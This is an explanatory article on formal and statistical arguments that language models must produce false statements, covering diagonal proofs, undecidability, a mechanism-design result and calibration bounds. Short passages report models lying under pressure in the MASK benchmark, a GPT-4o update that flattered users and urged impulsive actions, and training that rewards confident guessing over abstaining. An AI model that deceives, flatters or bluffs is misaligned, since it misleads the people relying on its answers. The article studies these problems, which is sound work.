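# Whether language models are mathematically driven to state falsehoods: the formal and incentive arguments

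## What does it mean to say that a language model is driven to state falsehoods?

A large language model is a computer program that takes some text and computes a probability for each word that might come next. It writes by drawing a word according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer many questions correctly, but in the same tone they also cite court cases and articles that don't exist and give wrong birthdays. Researchers call such false statements hallucinations.

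Since about 2023, several theorists have argued that hallucination is more than an engineering fault. Some offer proofs that every language model must be wrong on some inputs. Others derive a minimum error rate from the statistics of learning from text. Other arguments are about incentives. Developers grade models on tests that reward guessing, train them on the approval of people who cannot always check the answers, and earn money when users come back. Popular accounts often reduce all these arguments to the claim that language models are mathematically driven to lie. Here "driven" can only mean that something in the mathematics or the training makes false answers certain, or more probable than they would otherwise be, and does not imply that the model has a motive.

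### One question on its way through a chatbot

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from May 2025 of DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers asked it for the day and month of first author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

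A person's birthday is a good test case because it has one right answer and 364 wrong ones (ignoring leap years), and nobody could work it out from a pattern. Most people's birthdays appear in very few texts.

Building a chatbot starts with pretraining. Developers gather a huge amount of text and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the word that actually comes next. The penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual text. Suppose an obituary gives a woman's birthday as 4 April. A model that gave that date a probability of 1/365 incurs a penalty of about 5.9, and one that gave it 1/2 incurs about 0.7. Training lowers the average penalty. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that the text carries no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model receives only examples of fluent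 language. Where the text is mostly true and repeats the same facts, a model that predicts it well also gives true answers, which is how a model learns to complete "the capital of France is" correctly. For an obscure person's birthday, the model learns that a date comes next long before it learns which date.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

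A base model's answer to the birthday question is one draw from a distribution of possible answers, which researchers can estimate by asking many times. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) did this with factual and mathematical questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They grouped answers with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris") and took each group's share of the samples as the model's probability for that answer. For a stranger's birthday, one would expect the answers to be spread thinly across the calendar, with perhaps more on 1 January and a few samples that decline to answer. Three attempts would then produce three different dates.

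The next stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant. Developers first continue next-word training on examples of questions with good answers. Then they show a person two replies to the birthday question, say "14 October" and "I don't have a reliable date for that", and the person picks the better one. The developers use many thousands of such picks to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score for how much people would like it. In the final step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

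Nothing in this process checks the replies against a record of Kalai's birthday. The person comparing them may not know the date, and the reward model can only reproduce people's choices. If people tend to pick a definite date over "I don't know", definite dates will score higher.

RLHF is now one part of a larger post-training process. Lambert describes a newer method in which the reward comes from checking the answer, as one can with a sum. OpenAI (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says its reward signals are meant to measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model.

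Finally, developers choose among candidate versions. OpenAI says it uses automated tests, hands-on checks by experts, safety tests and small trials with real users, in which it looks at thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If two candidates differ only in that one guesses at unknown birthdays and the other admits ignorance, the guesser scores slightly higher on a test that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Choosing the guesser determines which model the public uses, though it doesn't change either model's parameters. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also argue that test scores guide the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development.

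### The terms

Researchers do not agree on what a hallucination is. Some use the word for any output that lacks support in the training data or the prompt, others for any output that is false. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every test should specify the "world" against which it judges the model. For example, suppose a user asks for a summary of a biography that misprints the subject's birthday. If the model silently corrects the date, its summary is accurate but unfaithful to the document. The arguments about falsehood require judging output by whether it is true, so here a hallucination means a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, whatever its cause. This includes errors copied faithfully from the training text but excludes fiction written on request.

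An abstention is a response such as "I don't know", which asserts nothing about the question. Because models can abstain, a factual question has three possible outcomes (a correct answer, an error or an abstention), and accuracy alone does not reveal the error rate. A model that gets 20 birthdays in 100 right may have got the other 80 wrong or abstained on all of them. The division is a little crude, since "sometime in autumn" would have been a true but imprecise answer about Kalai's birthday, and "I would guess October" is partly an answer and partly an abstention.

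A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often the corresponding events occur. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Similarly, if a chatbot is calibrated, then across the questions where it gives the same answer in 70% of samples, that answer is right about 70% of the time.

A model can be calibrated without being accurate. If it knows nothing about strangers' birthdays and gives each date a probability of 1/365, it is almost perfectly calibrated. But if it has to name a date for each stranger, it will be wrong about 364 times in 365.

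Calibration also varies between the stages of training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) before and after post-training, on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also widened the typical gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points, and the chat format added another 2.7. In the smaller of the two Qwen3 models, accuracy rose from 68% to 73% while the gap grew from 4 points to 24.

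Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. If a model gives an October birthday when asked neutrally but switches to March once the user claims to remember a March birthday, its sycophancy produces a false statement. But a model can also be sycophantic without getting any facts wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model had begun validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions, none of which requires a false statement.

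### False statements and lies

Lying is different from stating a falsehood. On the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it true. Someone who passes on a falsehood in good faith has therefore not lied. A lie can also turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner has lied, even though his comrade happens to be there.

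By this standard, DeepSeek-V3's three dates are lies only if the model held a different belief about the birthday and meant to mislead. If its probabilities were spread across many dates, it had no other date to hide. Because the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew the birthday, giving a date arguably implied a claim to know it, and that claim might be the lie. Showing this would take evidence about what the model believed about its own knowledge and what it was trying to do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers no such evidence, and its argument does not depend on any.

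*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides such evidence, at least roughly. Ren and colleagues treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a different answer, such as drafting a press statement for a client with something to hide, and count a lie when it contradicts its earlier answer. They built the intention to mislead into the scenarios and did not test for it separately. Still, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and to be less honest (−0.60), which shows that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions.

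Most of the theorems classify possible outputs as true or false, or as valid or erroneous, and bound the probability of the false or erroneous ones. They do not refer to beliefs or intentions, so they apply equally to a machine that deceives and to one that has no beliefs. Even if all their assumptions hold, these theorems cannot show that language models are driven to lie.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

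Even with lies set aside, "language models must state falsehoods" can mean at least three things:

- **Existence:** some input must get a false answer.
- **Rate:** on some kind of question, false answers must make up at least a certain share of the answers.
- **Training:** some stage of training or selection makes false answers more common than they would otherwise be.

It can be very easy to prove that a language model has some chance of stating a falsehood. Kalai and Vempala (2023) observe in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model which gives every string of text some positive probability, as language models commonly do, will hallucinate with positive probability. They regard this as a reason to study how often models hallucinate.

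An example about birthdays shows how much the claims differ. (The numbers in these examples are invented.) Suppose a chatbot looks up birthdays in a register of a million people, and one of the dates is misprinted. The chatbot will give a false date if asked about that person, so the existence claim holds. But if nobody ever asks, it never states a falsehood, so its error rate in use has no minimum above zero. Training didn't make the chatbot less accurate, either.

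If a model has no information about 1,000 strangers, cannot abstain, and names a random birthday for each, about 997 of its answers will be false. This minimum error rate is very high, and it isn't caused by training, since a model that had never seen any text could do no worse. Yet the model isn't certain to get any particular stranger's birthday wrong, because each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A minimum rate above zero means that false answers will eventually occur, but it doesn't establish the existence claim in its strict form, which requires a specific input on which the model is certain to fail.

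For the training claim, suppose a base model gives 10 false dates in 100 and otherwise abstains or gets the date right. The people comparing its replies dislike abstentions, and after RLHF it gives 40 false dates. This increase wasn't necessary, since people who valued an honest "I don't know" might have brought the 10 down to zero. Conversely, a theorem might guarantee that a certain kind of base model gives at least 20 false dates in 100, and post-training might then cut them to 5.

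The claims also need different evidence. No experiment on a chatbot can refute a valid existence proof, and such a proof does not show how often users will get false answers. A rate theorem can predict errors in use only with an estimate of how many questions of the relevant kind people ask. Testing the training claim requires comparing the same model before and after a training stage, or two models trained on different rewards.

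### How to read an impossibility theorem

A theorem about language models may define error differently from everyday usage. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* divides plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, and counts "I don't know" as valid. A theorem could instead count every output except the one correct answer as an error, and then an honest admission of ignorance would help to prove that the model "must err". The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a well-known argument for inevitability set in a "formal world" of computable functions, which are functions a computer program could calculate. To apply that argument to real models, a reader has to ask what in the formal world corresponds to a person asking for a birthday.

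A formal result also depends on its assumptions, especially about which models it covers: every possible model, every model trained in a certain way, or only calibrated ones. An unrealistic assumption does less to undermine a lower bound on mistakes if it favours the model. Kalai and his co-authors assume error-free training text, which does not exist, but errors in the text would be expected to make things worse, so the bound is no less credible when the assumption fails. However, if a bound depends on calibration and a post-trained chatbot is badly calibrated, the bound may guarantee nothing about that chatbot. Other assumptions fit only some subjects. For example, it is reasonable to treat birthdays as random and unrelated facts, but not spellings.

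Finally, the theorem's meaning depends on whether the model may abstain. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and neither would a perfect copy of an error-free source, as Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) note in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*. Kalai and colleagues describe a less trivial example, a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise abstains. So a theorem that every model errs must either count abstention as an error or rule out such programs by assumption.

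Kalai and Vempala's title says that calibrated language models must hallucinate. OpenAI's summary of the later paper, which both men co-wrote, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. The two statements are compatible because the first covers only calibrated models, and a model that always abstains is badly calibrated. It puts all its probability on a sentence that makes up only a small part of real text.

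## Is there a proof that every language model must sometimes be wrong?

Several proofs exist, and most adapt Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century proof that some infinite sets are larger than others. The best-known version for language models uses the formal world of computable functions mentioned above. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) describe such a world as a set of pairs, each containing a question and its only correct answer. They call the rule that assigns the correct answers the ground truth function. They define a language model as a program that accepts any string of text, always finishes, and returns one string as its answer. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it returns something other than the correct string for at least one question.

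### The diagonal argument

Suppose there are only three models, and someone asks each of them whether the numbers 1, 2 and 3 belong to a certain set.

| | Is 1 in the set? | Is 2 in the set? | Is 3 in the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

The truth in the last row comes from reversing the answers on the diagonal. Models 1 and 2 each answer yes about their own number, so the set excludes 1 and 2. Model 3 answers no about 3, so the set includes 3. Every model therefore makes at least one mistake. Models 1 and 3 make exactly one each, and Model 2 happens to get every answer wrong.

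The construction also works with infinitely many rows and columns. Xu and colleagues number all possible strings of text and use them as the questions. They give each model a separate row for every stage of its training, and interleave the rows so that each has a number. They define the correct answer to question *i* as the string that follows row *i*'s answer in the numbering, so row *i* is wrong on question *i*. The construction requires only that a program could list the models one after another, even if the list never ends. Current language models fit into such a list because their answering time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

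A slightly different truth function makes every model wrong infinitely often. Let the correct answer to question *i* be a string that differs from all of the first *i* rows' answers to that question. Row 1 is then wrong about every question, and row 1,000 is wrong about every question from the thousandth onwards.

Finally, Xu and colleagues apply the result to individual models. A single model forms a list of one, so for any computable model there is a computable truth function on which it errs infinitely often, at every stage of its training. They infer that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations by reasoning step by step or checking its work, since a model that does this is still a computable function.

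This last theorem covers all computable models, but the truth function on which a model fails may differ from model to model. No computable truth function could make them all fail, because a program that computes it would itself be a model that is always right. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that there is a single uncomputable truth function on which every computable model errs infinitely often.

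The theorems are also about learning. Xu and colleagues show that no fixed training procedure could produce an error-free model for every possible truth function. In one of their examples, the model has to learn an ordering, such as a ranking of songs. For any computable model, there is a computable ranking that contradicts its answers about certain pairs, even after it has been trained on other comparisons from that ranking. This is close to the problem of induction. A finite number of examples never settles what comes next, so whatever the model infers from them, some continuation makes it wrong.

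### A truth made to measure

In the table above, a fourth model that answered no, no and yes would have been right about everything. More generally, for any computable truth function, the program that computes it is a perfect model. The theorem for single models therefore rules out a model that would be right under every possible truth function, but a chatbot only has to be right under the actual one.

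Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give their own version of the diagonal proof and acknowledge that it presumes a truth function defined outside the set of models. Unlike the truth function in the proof, most facts do not depend on what the models answer. Kalai's birthday, for example, is in autumn regardless of the date DeepSeek-V3 gives.

Xu and colleagues argue that because their formal world is part of the real world, hallucinations that are inevitable in the first are also inevitable in the second. This step is the weakest part of the paper. The theorem shows that every real model gets some truth function wrong, but it takes a further argument to show that this function describes anything a person could ask about.

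Any real language model that must answer every question, and always gives the same answer to the same question, will get at least one wrong. Someone could write a short program that loads a copy of the model, asks it what the program will print, and then prints something else. If the person then asks the model the same question, it will give the same answer as its copy, and that answer will be wrong. The question does have a correct answer, which anyone can find by running the program. The example is rather contrived, though, and a model that is free to reply "I can't predict that" need not say anything false.

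In the formal world, even that reply counts as an error, because it is not the one correct string. But Xu and colleagues limit their result to models that eventually answer some question from outside their training data. They write that such a model will hallucinate "in some formal world". The same model may be right about everything in another formal world. They also exempt models that use search engines, databases or calculators, as popular chatbots now do, because these tools provide information about the truth beyond the training examples.

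The diagonal argument does not give an error rate either, even when there are infinitely many errors. Kalai and Vempala's statistical lower bound gives one, but it requires quite different assumptions.

### Questions that no program can answer

Some impossibility results use questions that weren't designed to defeat a model. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 8 such strings of length 3 and more than a trillion of length 40. A model whose running time grows only as a power of the input length must fail at this task once *n* is large enough. However, an unfinished list is not a false statement, and a model could reply that the list is too long.

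The halting problem comes closer to forcing a falsehood. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. His result also follows from a diagonal argument. Suppose a program H could do it. Then someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite of what H predicts. If D receives its own text, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

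Mohsin and colleagues turn this into a theorem about language models. Suppose a model answers every such question with either "halts" or "does not halt" and is wrong about only finitely many programs. Someone could put the correct answers for those programs in a table and use the model for all the others. The table and the model together would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

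This improves on the diagonal argument of Xu and colleagues, because whether a program halts doesn't depend on the model. People also really do ask chatbots whether a loop will end. The question is usually answerable, but it can be as hard as an open problem in mathematics, for example if the program searches for a counterexample to a conjecture and stops when it finds one.

But the model in this proof can give only two answers. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) contains a similar theorem, and says that a model faced with the halting problem must guess or refuse, and that hallucination is the result. If a hallucination is a false statement, only guessing can produce one.

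In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) make the much broader claim that every stage of a language model's work has a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations. These stages include compiling training data, retrieving facts, classifying the user's intent and generating text. They argue that no improvement in architecture, data or fact-checking can reduce this probability to zero. They base this on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and on the undecidability of three problems: whether a program halts (the halting problem), whether it accepts a given input, and whether it accepts any input at all.

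Gödel's theorem shows that if a formal theory is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list, then some of its sentences are neither provable nor refutable. According to Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Banerjee and colleagues use the theorem to argue that a model cannot verify its responses because its training set is incomplete. But a training set is incomplete in a different sense. If Kalai's birthday is missing, developers can add it, whereas adding an axiom to one of Gödel's theories leaves other sentences unprovable.

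Unprovable sentences don't make false statements unavoidable, either. Suzuki and colleagues mention the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute. A model that gives this as its answer is correct.

The steps that rely on undecidability have similar gaps. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey that presents a reduction of the same kind, argues that classifying users' intentions perfectly would solve an undecidable problem. But Banerjee and colleagues' example of a misread intention is the question "What is the meaning of lead?", which could be about the metal or about leadership, and a model can deal with that by asking the user. The survey also states that a model cannot predict how many words it will generate. In practice developers cap the length of responses, and being unable to predict an answer's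 length doesn't make the answer false. The non-zero probability could also be as small as one in a trillion.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Suzuki and colleagues accept that every computable model can be wrong on infinitely many questions, and prove that this is compatible with an error rate arbitrarily close to zero. They assume that questions arrive at random, some more often than others, and define the error rate as the probability that the model gets the next one wrong. The error rate can be that low because an infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability.

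For example, suppose a model errs on every question longer than *n* characters and on no others, and that such questions make up a share of 2<sup>−*n*</sup> of all those that users ask. Whatever *n* is, the model errs on infinitely many questions, because there is no limit to how long a question can be. But with *n* = 10 it errs about once in 1,000 questions, with *n* = 20 about once in a million, and with *n* = 40 about once in a trillion. Even if people asked a billion questions a day, the last of these would make a mistake only about once every three years. (Real questions are longer than this, but the same thing happens with any cut-off beyond which questions are rare enough. Real chatbots also limit the length of their input, so strictly speaking there are only finitely many questions for them to get wrong.)

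Suzuki and colleagues prove that a certain training method will very probably produce a model that meets a target error rate, given enough training examples that are all correct and drawn from the same distribution as the questions. The theorem holds for any assignment of correct answers, any distribution of questions, and any target above zero. They conclude that where hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

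The training method in their proof is rote memorisation. The model stores each question from its training data along with the answer, and repeats the answer if the same question comes up. If the question wasn't in the training data, it returns an empty string. With enough data, it will have stored nearly all the questions likely to come up, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. Using only 26 letters and a space, there are about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> strings of 17 characters, which is the length of "What is language?".

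Suzuki and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no other method can avoid this exponential growth without assumptions about the distribution or the correct answers. Real models need far less data because language has structure, which a memoriser doesn't exploit, so the theorem isn't an estimate of how much they need. It shows that the diagonal argument alone doesn't imply a noticeable error rate, but not that any real model's error rate is negligible.

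Suzuki and colleagues generally count the memoriser's empty string as an error, but an empty string asserts nothing, so it is an abstention. If the training examples are correct, the memoriser never states a falsehood.

### What abstention costs

In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) asks how much a system can answer without ever hallucinating. The paper considers yes-or-no questions and counts only wrong definite answers as hallucinations.

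Imamura's example comes from formal theories such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Some arithmetic sentences are provable from these axioms, some are refutable (their negation is provable), and by Gödel's theorem some are neither. A program can list all the provable sentences, and likewise all the refutable ones, by going through every possible proof. But no program that always finishes can answer yes to every provable sentence and no to every refutable one, even if any answer, including an abstention, is allowed on the rest. Logicians call the two sets computably inseparable.

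The reason is another diagonal argument. For any system that always finishes, a logician can use Gödel's methods to write a sentence G equivalent to "the system answers no to G".

- If the system answers no, someone can confirm this by running it, and the axioms are strong enough to turn the run into a proof of G. So G is provable, and the right answer was yes.
- If the system answers yes or abstains, a run of the system yields a refutation of G in the same way, and the right answer was no.

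The system can avoid a wrong answer about G only by abstaining, even though a refutation of G exists. A truthful system must abstain in this way on infinitely many sentences. If there were only finitely many, a table could supply the missing answers, as in the proof about the halting problem.

A program that doesn't have to finish can do better by looking for a proof and a refutation at the same time and answering as soon as it finds either. But if a sentence has neither, the search never ends, and the user gets no answer, not even "I don't know".

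The problem doesn't arise in some subjects. Imamura mentions Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, and for which an algorithm can correctly decide whether any sentence is true. Xu and colleagues still list it among the problems on which current models are bound to fail, because the time any such algorithm needs grows doubly exponentially with the length of the sentence.

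Imamura claims no new theorem of computability theory and makes no estimate of how often real models hallucinate. The result also leaves open what share of users' questions a truthful system would have to decline. As with the errors in the previous example, the forced abstentions could be infinite in number and still almost never matter. (Results about models that learn from examples point to another conflict, between avoiding invalid output and covering the full breadth of valid output.)

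### An auction inside the model

Karpowicz takes a different approach, based on mechanism design. This is the branch of economics that studies how to design rules, such as the rules of an auction, so that people with private information and their own interests produce a good overall result. In Karpowicz's model, the bidders are parts of a language model, such as its attention heads (components that pick out relevant words from earlier in the text). Each part holds some knowledge and competes to influence the answer, and the rules charge or credit it for its influence. There are four conditions that an ideal system would meet:

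- Each part does best by reporting its knowledge accurately, whatever the other parts report (truthfulness).
- The charges and credits add up to zero, which is meant to capture the idea that information cannot come from nowhere (conservation).
- No part with relevant knowledge loses by taking part (participation).
- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports (optimality).

Karpowicz proves that these conditions cannot all hold when the relevant knowledge is "contested", which roughly means that all the parts share a relevant fact and compete to assert it.

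A two-part case shows where the conflict comes from. Under the theorem's assumptions, truthfulness and optimality together determine each part's charge, except for an adjustment that may depend only on what the other part reports. For the charges to sum to zero, the two adjustments must always sum to the total credit the parts earned. Suppose both parts hold the same fact, worth 1. The total credit is 0 if neither reveals it and 1 if one or both do.

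Both adjustments start at 0, when neither part reveals anything. If only the second part reveals the fact, the adjustments must add up to 1, so the first part's adjustment must rise to 1. Likewise, the second part's adjustment must rise to 1 when the first part reveals the fact. When both reveal it, the adjustments therefore add up to 2, but the total credit is only 1. If the parts held two different facts, each worth 1, the total credit would be 2 and would match the adjustments.

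The theorem needs quite strong assumptions, as Karpowicz acknowledges. The parts' knowledge has to be independent, which is usually too strong an assumption for neural networks. The charges can balance if accurate reporting only has to be the best policy on average, or if some available answer expresses all the relevant truth. The proof doesn't use the participation condition, because the other three conditions already conflict.

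Even where the assumptions hold, a system can break one of the conditions without stating a falsehood. If it gives up optimality, it may produce a weaker answer, such as an unnecessary "I don't know". If it gives up participation, it may leave some knowledge unused. If it gives up truthfulness, some part misreports what it holds, which can make the answer false, but the other parts may outweigh it. If it gives up conservation, the accounts do not balance, which Karpowicz interprets as more confidence than the parts justify. The paper states explicitly that the theorem does not prove the output incorrect.

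Karpowicz's introductory example shows the difference. A user asks about the outcome of negotiations between two countries. The model has information that the talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement, but none about how they ended. It could invent an agreement that cuts tariffs by 15%, which would be a hallucination. It could also describe the talks and say that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz objects that users may find this second answer irritating and unsatisfying, but it is true and uses all the relevant information the model has.

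A second theorem in the paper, about parts that output probabilities, makes the excess confidence easy to calculate. Suppose two parts give the word that actually comes next probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the model averages these to 0.5. The penalty used in pretraining is 1.61 for the first part and 0.22 for the second, an average of 0.92, but only 0.69 for the combined forecast. The excess confidence is the difference, about 0.22. It would be the same if the word completed a false sentence.

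A third theorem shows that the gap is always positive in a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. But Karpowicz points out that dividing the model into different parts changes the size of the gap without changing the output, so the gap cannot determine whether the output is true.

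## Why does learning to predict true text still produce false statements?

Predicting text and writing true statements are different tasks. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives the example of Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If a friend types this into a phone, a good predictive keyboard will suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna", because people often write those words next. But if the same model writes its own sentence about Wilkins's lunch, drawing the food, restaurant and day according to their probabilities, the sentence will almost certainly be false. Each word is a sensible prediction, but nearly all the plausible combinations describe lunches Wilkins never had.

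Kalai and Vempala turned this observation into a lower bound on how often a model hallucinates. They later published a more general version with Nachum and Zhang in *Nature* in April 2026. The bound holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

### Telling valid statements from errors

The general version links writing valid statements to recognising them. Kalai and colleagues divide the plausible statements on a subject into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. In their is-it-valid problem, a classifier labels one statement at a time as valid or erroneous. Half of the statements are valid and come from the same source as the training text. The other half are errors picked at random from E. A classifier that gives every statement the same label is therefore wrong half the time.

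Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Nobody has to run this test on a real model. It is a way of measuring how well the model's probabilities separate valid statements from errors, and the theorem is:

**error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ**

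The error rate is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error. The misclassification rate is the share of statements in the is-it-valid task that the model labels wrongly. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is 1/364 for birthdays. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model writes a statement from above the threshold and how often the training source contains one.

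Suppose a source mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often. There are 1,000 true statements of the form "X was born on this date" and 364,000 false ones. The training text happens to include only 800 of the birthdays. The table compares five possible models. The penalty is the one used in pretraining, averaged over new text from the same source.

| Model | Average penalty | False statements | 2 × misclassification | δ | Lower bound |
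|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows all 1,000 birthdays | 6.91 | 0% | 0% | 0% | none |
| Knows 800, guesses 20% of the time | 8.09 | 19.9% | 20% | 0% | 19.7% |
| Knows 800, guesses 10% of the time | 8.13 | 10.0% | 20% | 10% | 9.7% |
| Knows 800, never guesses | infinite | 0% | 20% | 20% | none |
| Knows none, always guesses | 12.81 | 99.7% | 100% | 0% | 99.7% |

The model that guesses 20% of the time gives each birthday it knows a probability of 1/1,000. It spreads the remaining 20% over every possible date for the other 200 people, so each of those statements gets 1/365,000. This is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model labels them all as errors. It is wrong about the 200 true ones, which make up a tenth of the is-it-valid test. Doubling that tenth gives 20%, and subtracting 1/364 gives 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is slightly higher, because 364 in 365 of its guesses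 are false.

In the proof, the is-it-valid test gives equal weight to the source's text and to errors, so twice the misclassification rate is the share of the source's text that the model rejects plus the share of all errors that it accepts.

- Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|. The share of errors that the model accepts is therefore no greater than its probability of writing one of them.
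- The share of the source's text that the model rejects is, to within δ, the model's own probability of writing a statement from below the threshold. Some of those statements are errors. The rest are valid, and since there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, they add up to no more than |V|/|E|.

Adding these together shows that twice the misclassification rate is at most the sum of the probability of writing an accepted error, the probability of writing a rejected error, |V|/|E| and δ. The first two terms sum to the error rate, so rearranging gives the theorem.

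The same reasoning works when a model answers questions. The middle term is then the largest number of valid answers any question has, divided by the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. If "I don't know" counts as valid, a birthday question has two valid answers and 364 wrong ones, so the term is 2/364.

### Why pretraining makes δ small

Three of the models in the table have learned the same 800 birthdays and differ only in how often they guess. Pretraining favours the one that guesses most, because it has the lowest average penalty of the three, though most users would prefer the one that never guesses.

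The penalty is lowest when the model guesses exactly as often as the source contains something the model doesn't know. Here that is a fifth of the time, because a fifth of new text from the source is about the 200 people missing from the training data. A model that never guesses gives these sentences a probability of zero, so its penalty, minus the logarithm of that probability, is infinite. A model that guesses 10% of the time gives the familiar birthdays more probability than one that guesses a fifth of the time. Its penalty on them is therefore slightly lower, but this doesn't offset its higher penalty on the unfamiliar ones.

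Kalai and colleagues give a general version of this argument. Take the statements above the threshold, multiply their probabilities by a factor *s*, and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. If the model originally gave these statements a total probability of P, and they make up a share Q of the source, the average penalty changes by

**ln(1 − P + *s*P) − Q ln *s***

At *s* = 1, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this expression is P − Q, and its size is δ. For the model that guesses 10% of the time, P is 0.9 and Q is 0.8, so the slope is 0.1 and making *s* a little smaller would improve the model's predictions. Whenever δ isn't zero, some small adjustment would lower the penalty. A training process that keeps making such adjustments should end with a small δ, provided the model is flexible enough to allow them.

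The argument concerns the penalty on new text. On the training examples, the model that never guesses would do best of the three, with an average penalty of 6.68. A developer who trained a model to memorise its examples could therefore get a large δ and few errors. Developers try to avoid this by testing models on text left out of training, because a model that memorises its examples predicts other text poorly.

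A small δ is quite a weak requirement because it involves only one threshold. For example, the model in the table that knows no birthdays has a δ of zero. In principle, an auditor can easily estimate δ by sampling the training text and the model's output and comparing how many samples of each lie above the threshold.

The usual evidence that base models are calibrated is less direct. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, but the chart covers only a multiple-choice test. Kalai and Vempala note that this differs from calibration over the statements a model generates, which is intractable to measure for many models because each fact can be expressed in so many ways.

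### Counting facts that appear only once

In the example, the training text missed 20% of the source. Statisticians call this share the missing mass. Nobody can look it up for real text, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, in a paper about the frequencies of species.

Suppose a corpus has ten sentences about birthdays. Four give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give the birthday of a different stranger. Three of the ten sentences contain a fact that appears only once, so Turing's estimate is a 30% chance that the next sentence gives a birthday that isn't in the corpus.

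This is reasonable because, if we remove one of the ten sentences at random, the other nine will lack its fact only if it was about one of the strangers, and the chance of that is 3 in 10. The share of one-off facts therefore measures how often a sentence from this source states a fact that the others don't contain.

Ten sentences are too few for a reliable estimate. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues state a guarantee that, with 100 million sentences, the estimate has at least a 99% probability of being within 0.06 percentage points of the true value.

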